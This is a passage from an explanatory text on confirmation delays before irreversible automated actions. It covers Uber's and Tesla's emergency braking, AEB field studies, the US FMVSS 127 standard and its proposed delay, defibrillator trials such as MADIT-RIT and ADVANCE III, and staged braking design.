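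Another weakness of the rule was that it delayed braking only when there was least time. The system could brake moderately without waiting, but it had to wait before braking hard, which was usually needed because the hazard was already close. Unnecessary hard braking does the most harm, so it makes sense to require better evidence for it, but the system has to collect that evidence earlier. Uber's system began its one-second check only when it registered the emergency, after more than four seconds of tracking that it had mostly discarded.

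After the crash, Uber shortened the suppression period in steps and then removed it. Uber also allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of an unavoidable crash, and raised the limit on how quickly braking can build up from 5 to 20 m/s³. The tracker now keeps an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and the software accounts for the possibility that a pedestrian may cross anywhere. Uber changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

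In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The result is encouraging, but the simulation is not a strong test because the engineers already knew how the crash had happened.

Uber also reported no increase in false alarms or in hard braking for false hazards after it removed the wait. But by then it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, and the braking distance at 25 mph is a third of that at 43 mph. A car moving slowly on a familiar street can observe each object for longer before it has to decide, so this result doesn't show that the wait was unnecessary at 45 mph.

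### Phantom braking complaints

Drivers use the term "phantom braking" when a car slows suddenly for no visible reason. In February 2022, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an inquiry into phantom braking in about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. NHTSA closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action, and gave its reasons in *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026).

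NHTSA had received 1,182 complaints and Tesla had 25,731 reports, for a total of about 25,900 without duplicates. None involved a crash, injury or death. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed with nothing in their lane, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking.

The slowing happened only when the driver was using Tesla's cruise control or one of its more advanced driving functions, so it was not a failure of automatic emergency braking (AEB), which works all the time and comes with warning sounds and lights. Tesla did have a problem with AEB in late 2021, when it recalled almost 12,000 cars because a software fault could cause false collision warnings and unexpected emergency braking. NHTSA has also investigated unexpected emergency braking in Honda Accords and CR-Vs, and some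 owners reported crashes and injuries.

Some of the Tesla data were consistent with an effect from the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Radar doesn't react to shadows, so it could have provided evidence against a false camera detection caused by one. But radar also produces false detections, and the complaints don't show whether the older cars braked falsely less often overall. Slowing that lasts for one to three seconds also suggests that the errors persisted for many frames, although a brake command can outlast the detection that caused it. If the errors did persist, requiring a detection to last a few more frames before braking would have filtered out few of them.

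Complaint numbers also rise with publicity. NHTSA noted that complaints coincided with the recall, the opening of the inquiry and media coverage. The total rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 by mid-February 2022. Tesla released two software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022, and annual complaints fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. The updates probably helped, but some owners may have got used to the slowing or stopped using the function.

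Complaints also can't give a rate per hour, because nobody knows what share of incidents drivers report or how many hours they drove with the function switched on. If each of the 695,000 cars had covered 25,000 miles, there would have been one report for every 670,000 miles, or about every 22,000 hours at an average of 30 mph. That rate would appear to be within the limit used earlier, one false braking in 10,000 hours. But if drivers report only one incident in a hundred, the true rate is a hundred times higher.

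A regulator that relied on complaints would also hear much more about false activations than about misses. Drivers notice when a car brakes for nothing, but they have little reason to notice that a system would have missed a hazard, because they usually brake first. The absence of crashes in the Tesla inquiry is better evidence, since a crash is harder to overlook. NHTSA concluded that the cars had shown little danger to drivers, because the cars stayed in their lanes and kept enough distance from the vehicle behind to avoid a collision. It added that closing the inquiry was not a finding that no defect existed.

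### Sorting true activations from false ones

A better method is to record every activation and check what caused it. *Field Study of Heavy-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems* (Grove, Atwood and colleagues, 2016) followed 150 trucks from seven companies for a year, over more than 3 million miles. Each truck had a collision avoidance system from one of two makers and cameras that filmed the road and the driver. The researchers reviewed 6,000 activations, including every case of automatic braking, and sorted them by whether a real object had triggered them and whether the driver needed to avoid it.

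| Automatic braking activations | Maker A | Maker B |
|---|---|---|
| Real object, avoidance needed | 31% | 60% |
| Real object, no avoidance needed | 68% | 13% |
| No valid object in the truck's lane | 0.4% | 27% |

Grove and colleagues count only the activations in the last row as false, which makes maker A look far better. But braking for a real vehicle that poses no danger is also unnecessary. When both kinds are counted, 68% of maker A's activations were unnecessary, compared with 40% of maker B's, so maker B looks better, though neither figure is a rate per hour.

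The false activations were mild. Maker A's lasted 0.1 seconds on average and didn't slow the truck. Maker B's lasted 0.29 seconds at 0.15 g, which slows a truck by about 1 mph. The systems seem to have dropped most false objects soon after the brakes engaged.

Warnings about stationary objects were much less reliable, with 98% false for maker A and 97% for maker B. Overhead structures and objects beside a bend caused many of the false warnings. The systems did not brake for stationary objects but only warned the driver, and a false warning is annoying but can't cause a rear-end crash.

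*Field Study of Light-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems* (Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues, 2018) later provided data on a larger scale. The University of Michigan and General Motors collected data by radio from 1,021 Cadillacs, which drove almost 12 million miles over a year. The study covered automatic braking and a related function that adds force when the driver brakes in a panic. Together, the two functions activated 1.04 times per 10,000 miles, and 44% of the cars had no activations.

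Most activations were too small to matter, with 54% lasting no more than 0.08 seconds at 10 mph or less. Activations above 10 mph that lasted at least 0.16 seconds occurred 0.31 times per 10,000 miles. In these longer events, automatic braking alone slowed the car by an average of only 0.5 mph, compared with 16.2 mph in the ten events that combined both functions.

Full automatic braking made up 0.5% of all activations and occurred about once every 2 million miles. At an average of 30 mph, that is once in roughly 64,000 hours. Even if every full activation had been false, the rate would have been well within the limit of one in 10,000 hours. This is some of the best evidence that makers can keep hard false braking very rare, at least in a system that brakes late and seldom.

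Flannagan and colleagues had no video, so they couldn't check each activation. Instead, they looked for places where the brakes had activated more than once, since a bridge or a steep driveway might cause false braking every time a car passed. They found 55 such places, and 89% of the repeats happened at low speed, generally in driveways and car parks. No two cars had activations at the same place. They concluded that features of particular places were not a significant cause of unwanted braking. But 1,021 cars in 46 states will seldom pass the same spot, and the method can't find false braking caused by shadows, glare or other traffic.

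Even with good recordings, it can be hard to tell a true activation from a false one. As Betschinske and Peters (2025) explain, a simulation can run the same scene with and without automatic braking, but a road recording shows only one of these. The recorded positions and speeds are uncertain, and the driver's reaction changes the outcome. If the driver and the system brake together, the recording doesn't show whether there would have been a crash without automatic braking. Drivers also braked in about half of the Cadillacs' automatic braking events.

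### How many crashes emergency braking prevents

The motoring organisation AAA (2024) cites NHTSA studies in which emergency braking reduced rear-end crashes by up to 49%. If that figure is right, even a system that makers tune to miss many hazards can prevent almost half of the crashes it is mainly designed for. The figure does not cover pedestrians, who are harder to detect. A full account of the benefit would also include crashes in which the equipped car is hit from behind, since false braking could cause these.

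Flannagan and colleagues made two comparisons of severe crashes, which the cars reported automatically when an airbag fired or the speed changed sharply. The 1,021 Cadillacs reported two frontal crashes, compared with the 11 expected from an older study of cars without emergency braking. If 11 was the right number, two or fewer would happen by chance in only about one in 800 such studies. However, the drivers and cars in the older study may have differed too much from the Cadillacs and their drivers for a fair comparison.

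Their second comparison used a much larger group of the same models, with and without the system. The equipped cars had 17% fewer severe crashes of all kinds. This figure is more believable, and it already accounts for severe crashes caused by false braking because it includes crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind. But the comparison wasn't randomised. Buyers who pay for safety equipment may drive more carefully, and the cars may also have differed in other equipment.

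Grove and colleagues found no rear-end crashes of the kind the trucks' systems were meant to prevent. But with no crashes in 3 million miles, the true rate could still be as high as one per million miles at 95% confidence. Field studies of this size can measure how often brakes activate, but they are too small to measure the rate of rare crashes.

The evidence on production cars therefore favours emergency braking despite its false activations, but it comes mostly from systems that brake late and rarely. It doesn't show whether the benefits would still outweigh the harm from false activations if manufacturers made their systems more sensitive to prevent more crashes.

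### What the US standard tests

A 2021 law required the US government to set a minimum standard for AEB, and NHTSA adopted one in May 2024. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), known as FMVSS 127, applies to new cars, vans and pickups of up to 10,000 pounds. It requires a collision warning, and automatic braking if the driver doesn't respond. In November 2024, NHTSA corrected details of the rule, including an error in the test with a partly hidden pedestrian, and rejected the other changes petitioners had requested.

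Automatic emergency braking has to operate at up to 90 mph for vehicles ahead and up to 45 mph for pedestrians, as Perez reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026). In track tests, the car must avoid hitting other vehicles at up to 62 mph and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness.

These tests are much harder than the ones makers have passed so far. In 2016, twenty makers promised to fit AEB to at least 95% of their light vehicles. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, reports that the last of them has now met that goal. To count, a system only had to reduce the car's speed by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. Many current systems do much better.

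Higher speeds make the decision harder because the car must decide from farther away. With a total response time of 0.93 seconds, as in the earlier example, and a deceleration of 8 m/s², a car approaching a stationary vehicle needs 18 metres to stop from 25 mph and 74 metres from 62 mph. At four times the distance, the vehicle ahead appears a quarter as tall and covers about a sixteenth as many pixels. The car must also decide 2.7 seconds before it would hit the vehicle instead of 1.6, and a driver who intends to change lanes may not yet have started to steer. More apparent hazards will therefore disappear without emergency braking, so a system that brakes for all of them will brake unnecessarily more often.

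The standard keeps two tests for false activation from NHTSA's 2023 proposal. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover trenches during roadworks. The plate reflects radar strongly. In the other, the car passes between two parked cars. The car approaches at 80 km/h in both tests and fails if it adds 0.25 g or more of braking. An average false activation from maker B's truck system, at 0.15 g, would have passed.

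One or two test runs can reveal a systematic error, such as a radar that always mistakes a steel plate for an obstacle, but the tests can't measure how often a car brakes for nothing in ordinary driving. Ten runs without braking would show with 95% confidence only that the car brakes in fewer than 26% of such runs. Showing that false activations are rarer than one in 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 hours of varied driving, as calculated earlier. A maker can also tune its system to ignore steel plates and parked cars without reducing its response to shadows.

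When NHTSA wrote the rule, it discussed two alternatives to these tests, which were having makers document that they had followed an approved development process and requiring cars to store data about their activations. Stored data would address the main weakness of complaints because it would include every activation, even those drivers didn't report. But someone would still have to decide which activations were false, which is difficult for the reasons Betschinske and Peters describe.

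The equivalent United Nations rule, Regulation No. 152, applies in the European Union, Japan and elsewhere, and requires less at high speed. Braking for other vehicles must work from 10 to 60 km/h, and the car must avoid hitting a stationary car from speeds of up to about 40 km/h. The regulation relies more on the design process to prevent false activations. Before selling the car, the maker must convince an approval authority that the system avoids braking when no collision is imminent.

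US makers certify their own cars, so NHTSA needs tests it can repeat on a car it has bought. An approval authority can consider many more situations than two track tests cover, but its judgement depends on the quality of the evidence the maker provides. Neither rule requires a measured rate of false activations per hour.

### The proposed delay to 2031

FMVSS 127 was due to apply to major makers from September 2029. Harris, Cheatum and Brown report in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026) that, by April 2026, a court challenge to the rule was on hold and the Department of Transportation had given notice of a delay. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the date for major makers to September 2031, and the date for small makers and companies that complete or modify vehicles from 2030 to 2032.

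NHTSA gave its reasons in a press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Administrator Jonathan Morrison said the technology had progressed less than expected and that manufacturers needed time to make their systems reliable and trusted. Early results from NHTSA's tests of 2025 models showed that cars had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The proposal also sets out how NHTSA would check that a system can detect its own faults, and clarifies how far test speeds may vary.

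Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a group of insurers and consumer, medical and safety organisations, opposed the extension. In *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), she called it an unnecessary delay that would put road users at further risk. She argued that carmakers had been given more than five years and that about 90% of new cars already had some form of AEB. She also found it hard to reconcile the delay with the government's efforts to speed up driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

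The 90% figure is not evidence against NHTSA's point, because a car can have AEB and still be far from passing a test at 62 mph. NHTSA's test results show that 2025 models would often fail, as might be expected of cars built four years before the deadline, but that doesn't mean makers couldn't meet the requirement by 2029 or that meeting it would cause more false braking.

Delaying the standard would also cause harm. Chase cites NHTSA's conservative estimate that it would save hundreds of lives and prevent thousands of injuries a year. Makers may improve their systems without the standard, as they did when the IIHS introduced harder tests, so the harm from two more years of delay is probably smaller than that estimate implies. If makers rushed to meet the deadline by lowering their thresholds, rear-end crashes and drivers switching the system off would cancel some of the benefit. In the Cadillac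 study, where activations were rare, drivers left the full system on for 96% of driving time.

Which of these effects is larger depends on how often current systems brake for nothing, and how often they would if they had to pass the new tests. NHTSA has asked the public and the industry for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking, and has given them 60 days to respond.

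## Randomised trials of longer confirmation in heart defibrillators

Comparisons of cars with and without emergency braking can mislead because the cars and their buyers differ in other ways. Randomised trials have avoided this problem for a medical device that makes a similar decision, the implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD). Doctors place it under the skin of the chest, usually with a wire into the heart, to detect dangerously fast rhythms. It has to recognise them in a noisy electrical signal, and a shock cannot be undone. Its confirmation rule is a software setting, so researchers can randomly assign different settings to patients and compare the outcomes.

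The device is designed to detect two rhythms in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast beat that may be harmless for a while or may make the patient collapse. Ventricular fibrillation is a chaotic quivering that pumps almost no blood and kills within minutes. Rhythms from the upper chambers can also make the ventricles beat fast, but they rarely need a shock.

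### Counting heartbeats

An ICD measures the interval between heartbeats and counts it as fast if it is shorter than a programmed cutoff. A common rule requires 18 of the last 24 intervals to be fast, and a stricter one requires 30 of the last 40. These are M-of-N rules like those in radar, with heartbeats instead of frames. At 200 beats per minute, each interval lasts 300 milliseconds, so the first rule takes at least 5.4 seconds and the second at least 9.

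Both rules allow a quarter of the intervals to be slow. This tolerance is necessary because the signal during fibrillation varies in strength, so the defibrillator can miss a beat and record two short intervals as one long one.

Once the rule is satisfied, the device can try a burst of rapid pacing, which often stops a tachycardia without a shock. It can also charge its capacitor and deliver a shock. Cardiologists call a treatment inappropriate if it was a false activation, with no dangerous ventricular rhythm present. They call it appropriate but unnecessary if the rhythm was real but would have stopped by itself, or if pacing could have replaced a shock. The truck study similarly distinguished false from unnecessary braking.

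According to *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy*, an inappropriate shock is painful and frightening and can trigger a dangerous heart rhythm, while a late shock may allow the patient to lose consciousness and be injured in a fall. A shock usually still works if it comes a few seconds late, but the same delay in braking would cause a car to hit a pedestrian.

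### MADIT-RIT: a longer wait or a higher cutoff

In the MADIT-RIT trial, published in 2012, Arthur Moss and colleagues randomly assigned 1,500 patients to one of three ICD settings and followed them for an average of 1.4 years. All the patients had an ICD for primary prevention, meaning that they were at high risk of a life-threatening arrhythmia but had not yet had one. The next table gives the delay before treatment for each heart rate (in beats per minute).

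| Group | 170–199 | 200–249 | 250 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5 s | 1 s | 1 s |
| High cutoff | no treatment | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Long delay | 60 s | 12 s | 2.5 s |

The high-cutoff group was 79% less likely than the conventional group to have a first inappropriate treatment at any given time (hazard ratio 0.21, 95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.34). The long-delay group was 76% less likely (0.24, 0.15 to 0.40). Waiting longer therefore reduced inappropriate treatment almost as much as ignoring all rhythms below 200 beats per minute, even though the long-delay group kept the conventional cutoff of 170. Fainting did not differ significantly between the groups.

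The death rate was 55% lower with the high cutoff (0.45, 0.24 to 0.85) and 44% lower with the long delay (0.56, 0.30 to 1.02). The interval for the long delay just includes no effect, so the evidence that waiting alone saves lives is suggestive at best. Devices in the high-cutoff group also waited 1.5 seconds longer than those in the conventional group at heart rates of 200 beats per minute and above, so the cutoff may not account for all of that group's lower death rate.

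The rate cutoff works like a single-frame threshold, so a tachycardia that stays at 190 beats per minute is never treated if the cutoff is 200. A longer count only delays treatment, provided the rhythm keeps satisfying the rule. *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies*, a 2024 review, cites case reports in which a slow, undetected tachycardia led to worsening heart failure or acute liver failure. However, *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 primary-prevention patients whose devices treated only rhythms above 220 beats per minute. About 2% a year received inappropriate treatment, and no deaths were attributed to the setting, but the registry had no randomised comparison group.

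### ADVANCE III: the same cutoff and twelve more beats

ADVANCE III was a cleaner test of waiting because it changed only the number of intervals needed for detection. In *Effect of long-detection interval vs standard-detection interval for implantable cardioverter-defibrillators*, Gasparini, Proclemer and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 948 patients to 30 of 40 intervals and 954 to 18 of 24. Patients did not know which setting they had. Three quarters had the device for primary prevention, and median follow-up was 12 months. The main cutoff in both groups was 320 milliseconds, or 188 beats per minute.

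| Events per 100 patient-years | 18 of 24 | 30 of 40 | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All treatments | 67 | 42 | 0.63 (0.51–0.78) |
| Pacing | 37 | 23 | 0.58 (0.47–0.72) |
| Shocks | 30 | 19 | 0.77 (0.59–1.01) |
| First inappropriate shock | 11.6 | 5.1 | 0.55 (0.36–0.85) |
| Fainting caused by arrhythmia | 1.9 | 3.1 | 1.60 (0.76–3.41) |
| Deaths | 6.3 | 5.5 | 0.87 (not significant) |

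The ratios differ somewhat from those calculated from the raw rates, presumably because they come from a statistical model. The reduction in inappropriate shocks is clear, but the reduction in total shocks is slightly less certain because its interval just includes no effect.

The case for longer confirmation is weakest on fainting. Gasparini and colleagues found no significant difference, but the confidence interval runs from a 24% reduction to more than three times as many faints. If the point estimates are correct, then per 100 patients a year the longer count caused about one extra faint and prevented 25 treatments, 11 of them shocks. Most patients would probably accept that trade-off, though someone who drives or works at heights might not.

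A later trial, *Extended Detection Time to Reduce Shocks Is Safe in Secondary Prevention Patients*, is more reassuring about fainting. It studied people who had already had a dangerous arrhythmia and were therefore more likely to need a shock. In both groups, 96% remained free of fainting from any cause, and the trial showed non-inferiority, meaning that longer detection was not worse by more than a set margin. Treated episodes of what the device classed as fibrillation fell from 1.48 to 0.44 per patient per year. The time to the first treatment did not change, so the benefit seems to have come mainly from preventing repeated treatments in the same patients.

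### Why waiting removed so many treatments

Extra heartbeats can expose a false detection, as extra frames do when a roadside post triggers one, but they also give a real arrhythmia time to end. *State of the art of ICD programming* cites an earlier trial, PainFREE Rx II, in which devices began charging once 18 of 24 intervals were fast. Charging took a median of 3.3 seconds, and 34% of the fast tachycardias in the shock group stopped during that time.

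That figure comes close to predicting the result of ADVANCE III. Twelve more intervals at 200 beats per minute take 3.6 seconds. If tachycardias kept stopping at the PainFREE rate, 36% would end during the extra wait. Arenal, Proclemer and colleagues (2016), in *Different impact of long-detection interval and anti-tachycardia pacing in reducing unnecessary shocks*, examined the fast ventricular tachycardias that devices treated in ADVANCE III. There were 208 with the shorter count and 138 with the longer one, which is 34% fewer in groups of almost equal size. (Their statistical estimate of the reduction is 39%.)

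Pacing also appeared less effective after the longer count, stopping 52% of the treated tachycardias compared with 63% after the shorter count. A tachycardia might become harder to stop the longer it lasts, but the difference could also arise because the easiest cases ended on their own during the longer wait. With the shorter count, pacing was counted as successful in 130 of 208 episodes. If 70 of those successes would have happened without pacing, then pacing stopped only 60 of the remaining 138 episodes, or 43%. The 52% observed after the longer count is higher than that, so the difference can be explained without any harmful effect of waiting.

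Arenal and colleagues estimate that a device using the shorter count and only shocks would have shocked all 208 episodes. Combining the longer count with one burst of pacing left 66 episodes that needed a shock. The devices paced while charging, so pacing did not delay the shock. Pacing or the first shock ended 92% of episodes after the shorter count and 94% after the longer one.

Waiting for more beats also prevents some false activations, because a fast rhythm from the upper chambers may slow below the cutoff before the count is complete. If the rhythm continues, it can look much the same after 40 beats as after 24, just as a figure on a billboard looks the same in every frame. The device then needs other evidence, such as the shape of the signal or whether the rhythm started suddenly.

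### Whether fewer shocks mean fewer deaths

Tan, Wilton and colleagues (2014) combined studies of settings designed to reduce treatment. In the four randomised trials, these settings lowered mortality by 26% (confidence interval 11% to 40%) and did not significantly change the risk of fainting. The analysis mixed higher cutoffs, longer counts and other changes, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from waiting longer.

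One possible explanation is that shocks damage the heart. *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)* reports that patients who had an inappropriate shock in the earlier MADIT-II trial were twice as likely to die. But sicker patients also have more of the rhythms that trigger shocks. The same overview cites a study in which repeated shocks caused by atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the upper chambers, were associated with a worse outlook, while shocks caused by a faulty wire were not, which suggests that the underlying disease is responsible. MADIT-RIT avoids this bias because it was randomised, so its fall in deaths is better evidence that unnecessary treatment does harm.

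ADVANCE III did not confirm the fall in deaths seen in MADIT-RIT. The American College of Cardiology's *Avoid Delivering Therapies for Nonsustained Arrhythmias in ICD Patients* (2014) suggests that the trials' different delays could be the reason. MADIT-RIT's conventional setting treated rhythms above 200 beats per minute after one second, while even the shorter beat count in ADVANCE III took more than five seconds at that rate. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the first few seconds of waiting. Chance could also explain the difference, because both estimates are imprecise and a moderate reduction in deaths would be consistent with either trial.

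Following the trials, a 2015 consensus from four heart rhythm societies recommended that, for primary prevention, a fast rhythm should last 6 to 12 seconds or 30 intervals before treatment. Healio (2016) reports that the panel gave both the recommendation and the evidence its strongest grade. In 2019 the societies added settings for each company's devices.

### Patients whose devices did not fire in time

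Bruce Wilkoff, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, advised "waiting for certainty of detection" in an editorial accompanying MADIT-RIT (quoted in Stuart, *AHA: Patients benefit with changes in ICD programming*). He accepted that doctors would systematically miss some important arrhythmias as a result.

Thøgersen, Larsen and colleagues (2017), in *Failure to Treat Life-Threatening Ventricular Tachyarrhythmias in Contemporary Implantable Cardioverter–Defibrillators*, collected ten cases, from four hospitals, in which the device worked normally but failed to treat fibrillation in time. Five patients died of untreated fibrillation, four needed an external defibrillator, and a delayed shock from the implanted device rescued one.

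One patient's device detected fibrillation and started charging, but missed so many weak beats that it classified the rhythm as normal and cancelled the shock about nine seconds after detection. Paramedics restarted his heart 13 minutes after he collapsed, but he died of brain damage. In another patient, the device never sensed 30 fast intervals out of 40. It had a second rule for slower tachycardias, but that rule required consecutive fast intervals. This made it as fragile as the rule in the earlier pedestrian example, because each apparent pause reset the count to zero.

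These cases don't show that long counts alone are dangerous. In nine of the ten patients, the fibrillation did not meet the programmed criteria, which usually combined a count with a high heart-rate cutoff. Seven of the ten had cutoffs that followed the general guidance, but no published trial had tested those cutoffs in their manufacturer's devices. Thøgersen and colleagues found no failure of the first shock in patients whose settings matched those used in a trial of their make of device.

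Nobody knows how common such failures are. Patients feel and report unnecessary shocks, but a fatal failure to shock can go unnoticed because hospitals rarely read the device after a death. Monkhouse's *When ICDs Do Not Deliver* describes a review of 849 patients at Barts Heart Centre in London that found no undetected arrhythmias over an average of 20 months. The centre later identified six patients, from a clinic of more than 4,000, who had died without the shocks they needed. Staff had read the devices of only 21 patients after death, including these six, so the true number could be higher. US reports of untreated arrhythmias rose faster than the number of implants between 2019 and 2023, but it is not known whether longer counts and higher cutoffs caused the rise.

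The randomised trials count every death, including deaths from missed fibrillation, so they measure the net effect of a setting. But they are too small to detect a rare failure. If a longer count caused one death per thousand patients each year, there would be only about one such death a year in a group the size of ADVANCE III's.

### Delayed alarms on hospital wards

The same trade-off applies to hospital monitors, although a false alarm there only calls a nurse. *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization for general care units* simulated different alarm settings on 94,575 hours of recordings from 3,430 patients. The next table shows the expected number of low-oxygen alarms per patient per day. The columns give the blood oxygen saturation threshold, and the rows give how long saturation must stay below it before the alarm sounds.

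| Delay | 83% | 85% | 87% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 1.9 | 4.8 | 12.3 |
| 30 s | 1.5 | 3.7 | 9.6 |
| 40 s | 1.1 | 2.7 | 7.2 |

With the alarm threshold at 85% saturation, lengthening the delay from 20 to 40 seconds removes 44% of alarms. Lowering the threshold to 83% removes 60%, but a patient whose saturation stays at 84% would then never trigger an alarm. Waiting 20 seconds longer seems safer, because a nurse would probably take longer than that to reach the bed. The simulation only counts alarms, so it can't show whether any patient would have come to harm.

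### How far the results apply to vehicles

The trials show that a longer count can prevent many false activations with little measurable harm when the decision can wait a few seconds. A car can rarely wait that long, because at 50 km/h it would travel another 50 metres in the extra 3.6 seconds used in ADVANCE III.

Some road hazards also end by themselves, such as when a pedestrian steps back or the car ahead turns off the road. Waiting then has the same two benefits as it does with defibrillators, but only while the car can still stop in time.

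ICDs also mostly use hand-written rules. Thøgersen and colleagues could trace a failure to a particular counter that had reset to zero, which is much harder to do with a neural network's score. Even so, settings that worked in one company's devices failed in another's. A confirmation delay tested with one car's detector therefore needs retesting with a different detector.

The trials' method may be more useful to carmakers than the delays they tested. A maker could randomly assign two confirmation settings, both already judged safe, across cars of the same model. ADVANCE III recorded 903 treatments in a year, but the Cadillacs in the Michigan study braked fully on their own only about once every 2 million miles. Collecting as many events would take about 1.8 billion miles, or roughly 150,000 cars driving for a year.

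## Designing actions that cannot be undone

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its main effects once it starts. Irreversibility is a matter of degree, because even a warning has some lasting effect.

| Action | When the system can still stop it | What a false activation can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | at any time | annoyance, less trust in later warnings |
| Light braking | at any time | a slightly lower speed |
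| Full braking | at any time | a much lower speed, perhaps a rear-end crash |
| Airbag | until the igniter fires | injuries, a distracted driver |
| Missile | usually until launch | deaths |

Later frames often reveal a false detection, and stopping the action at that point limits the harm. An airbag does its harm as soon as it fires, so the evidence has to be good enough before then.

Each action therefore needs its own limit. In the earlier comparison, the limit for full braking was 5%, because a false activation did 1 unit of harm and a miss did 19. By the same formula, if light braking does 0.02 units of harm when there is no hazard and prevents 2 when there is one, its limit is about 1%. If shooting down a friendly aircraft is as bad as letting an enemy missile through, the limit for firing is 50%.

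A recent recall shows how rare false airbag deployments have to be. In April 2026, Honda recalled 440,830 Odyssey minivans because, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V227* (2026), incorrect software settings could fire the side airbags when the van hit a pothole or speed bump. Jalopnik's *Honda Recalls 440,830 Odyssey Minivans For Rear Curtain Airbags That May Deploy* reports 25 injuries, no deaths and 130 warranty claims. If the vans had averaged 300 hours of driving a year for six years, that is one claim in about six million hours. The limit used earlier for false braking, one in 10,000 hours, would allow about 600 times as many. Some owners may not have made a claim, but Honda had to recall the vans even though the true rate was probably far below that limit.

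### A three-stage response to the pedestrian

A system can take a mild step on weak evidence and wait for more evidence before taking harsher ones. Suppose the pedestrian from the earlier tables, whom the detector reported in frames 1, 2, 4 and 6, stays in view and is reported again in frames 7, 9, 10, 12 and 13. The next table shows a car's response in three stages. The last column gives false activations at the roadside post, assuming independent frames.

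| Stage | Rule | Starts at frame | False activations at the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-fill the brakes | 1 detection | 1 | 5,130 per hour |
| Warn the driver and brake at 2 m/s² | 5 of 7 | 7 | 1 in 2.3 hours |
| Brake at 8 m/s² | 9 of 13 | 13 | 0.8 in 10,000 hours |

Pre-filling the brakes doesn't slow the car, so the people inside would hardly notice if it were triggered by mistake. In the best result from the track tests described earlier, it shortened the brake response from 0.30 to 0.19 seconds, which would save 1.5 metres at 50 km/h. Light braking takes effect 0.2 seconds before full braking and saves another 0.7 metres. Together they cut the stopping distance from 25.0 to 22.7 metres. If the pedestrian appears 22.7 metres ahead, the three-stage car just stops in time, while a car with only the last stage hits them at 22 km/h.

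Most of that gain comes from the step nobody notices. Light braking helps more when the wait before hard braking is longer. If it starts a full second before hard braking, it saves 4.2 metres, which gives the system time for about ten more frames. Some cars tighten seat belts in a similar way, using an electric motor before a likely crash and an explosive charge only in the crash itself.

Staging fails when the same error can trigger every stage. If false hits have an 80% chance of persisting into the next frame, the post triggers light braking about 440 times an hour and full braking about 190 times. Staging also can't help when a pedestrian steps out at the last point where the car can still stop, because there is no time for light braking first.

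### The car behind

Unnecessary braking is dangerous mainly because the car behind may hit the braking car. The next table gives the gap needed to avoid a collision if both cars are travelling at 50 km/h and the rear driver reacts after 1.5 seconds, then brakes at 8 m/s².

| False braking by the car in front | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| 2 m/s² for 1 second | 2.3 m |
| 2 m/s² to a standstill | 3 m |
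| 8 m/s² for 0.5 seconds | 6 m |
| 8 m/s² for 1 second | 12 m |
| 8 m/s² to a standstill | 21 m |

A driver following one second behind has a gap of 14 metres, which is enough in every case except hard braking to a standstill. Capping the force or duration of braking can therefore prevent many rear-end crashes, even if the detector makes just as many mistakes.

Even mild braking needs a time limit, because it can cause a crash. If the driver behind is looking at a phone and never reacts, braking at 2 m/s² closes the 14-metre gap in 3.7 seconds, and the impact speed is 27 km/h. Limiting the braking to one second extends the time to impact to 7.5 seconds and reduces the impact speed to 7 km/h.

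A cap on braking time also limits how much the system can slow the car for a real pedestrian. Half a second of braking at 8 m/s² takes only 14 km/h off the car's speed. The system should therefore be able to extend the braking if new evidence supports it. At 30 frames a second, the camera captures 15 more frames in that half second.

### Brake lightly now or wait for confirmation

The argument for early, light braking is that it does little harm if there is no hazard and gains time if there is one. It can start sooner than hard braking because its false activations don't have to be as rare. About 25,900 reports of Tesla cars slowing for no reason included no known crash, which gives this view some support.

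The case for waiting is that mild mistakes add up. In the three-stage example, false light braking is about 5,000 times as common as false hard braking. If one instance of false light braking does more than a five-thousandth of the harm of one instance of false hard braking, light braking does more harm in total. The Tesla reports also show how much drivers dislike unexplained slowing, and a driver who switches the system off because of it loses protection against real hazards.

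A stricter 7-of-10 rule would falsely trigger light braking at the post about once every 170 hours instead of every 2.3. But light braking would then start only three frames before full braking and save about 0.35 metres instead of 0.7.

The better choice depends on how long confirmation takes. When it takes less than half a second, as here, silent preparation gives most of the benefit, and light braking adds too little to justify its false activations. When it takes a second or more, as it might for an unclear object far ahead on a fast road, light braking with a time limit is more worthwhile. A car with a rear-facing radar could skip light braking when another vehicle is following closely.

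### When to release the brakes

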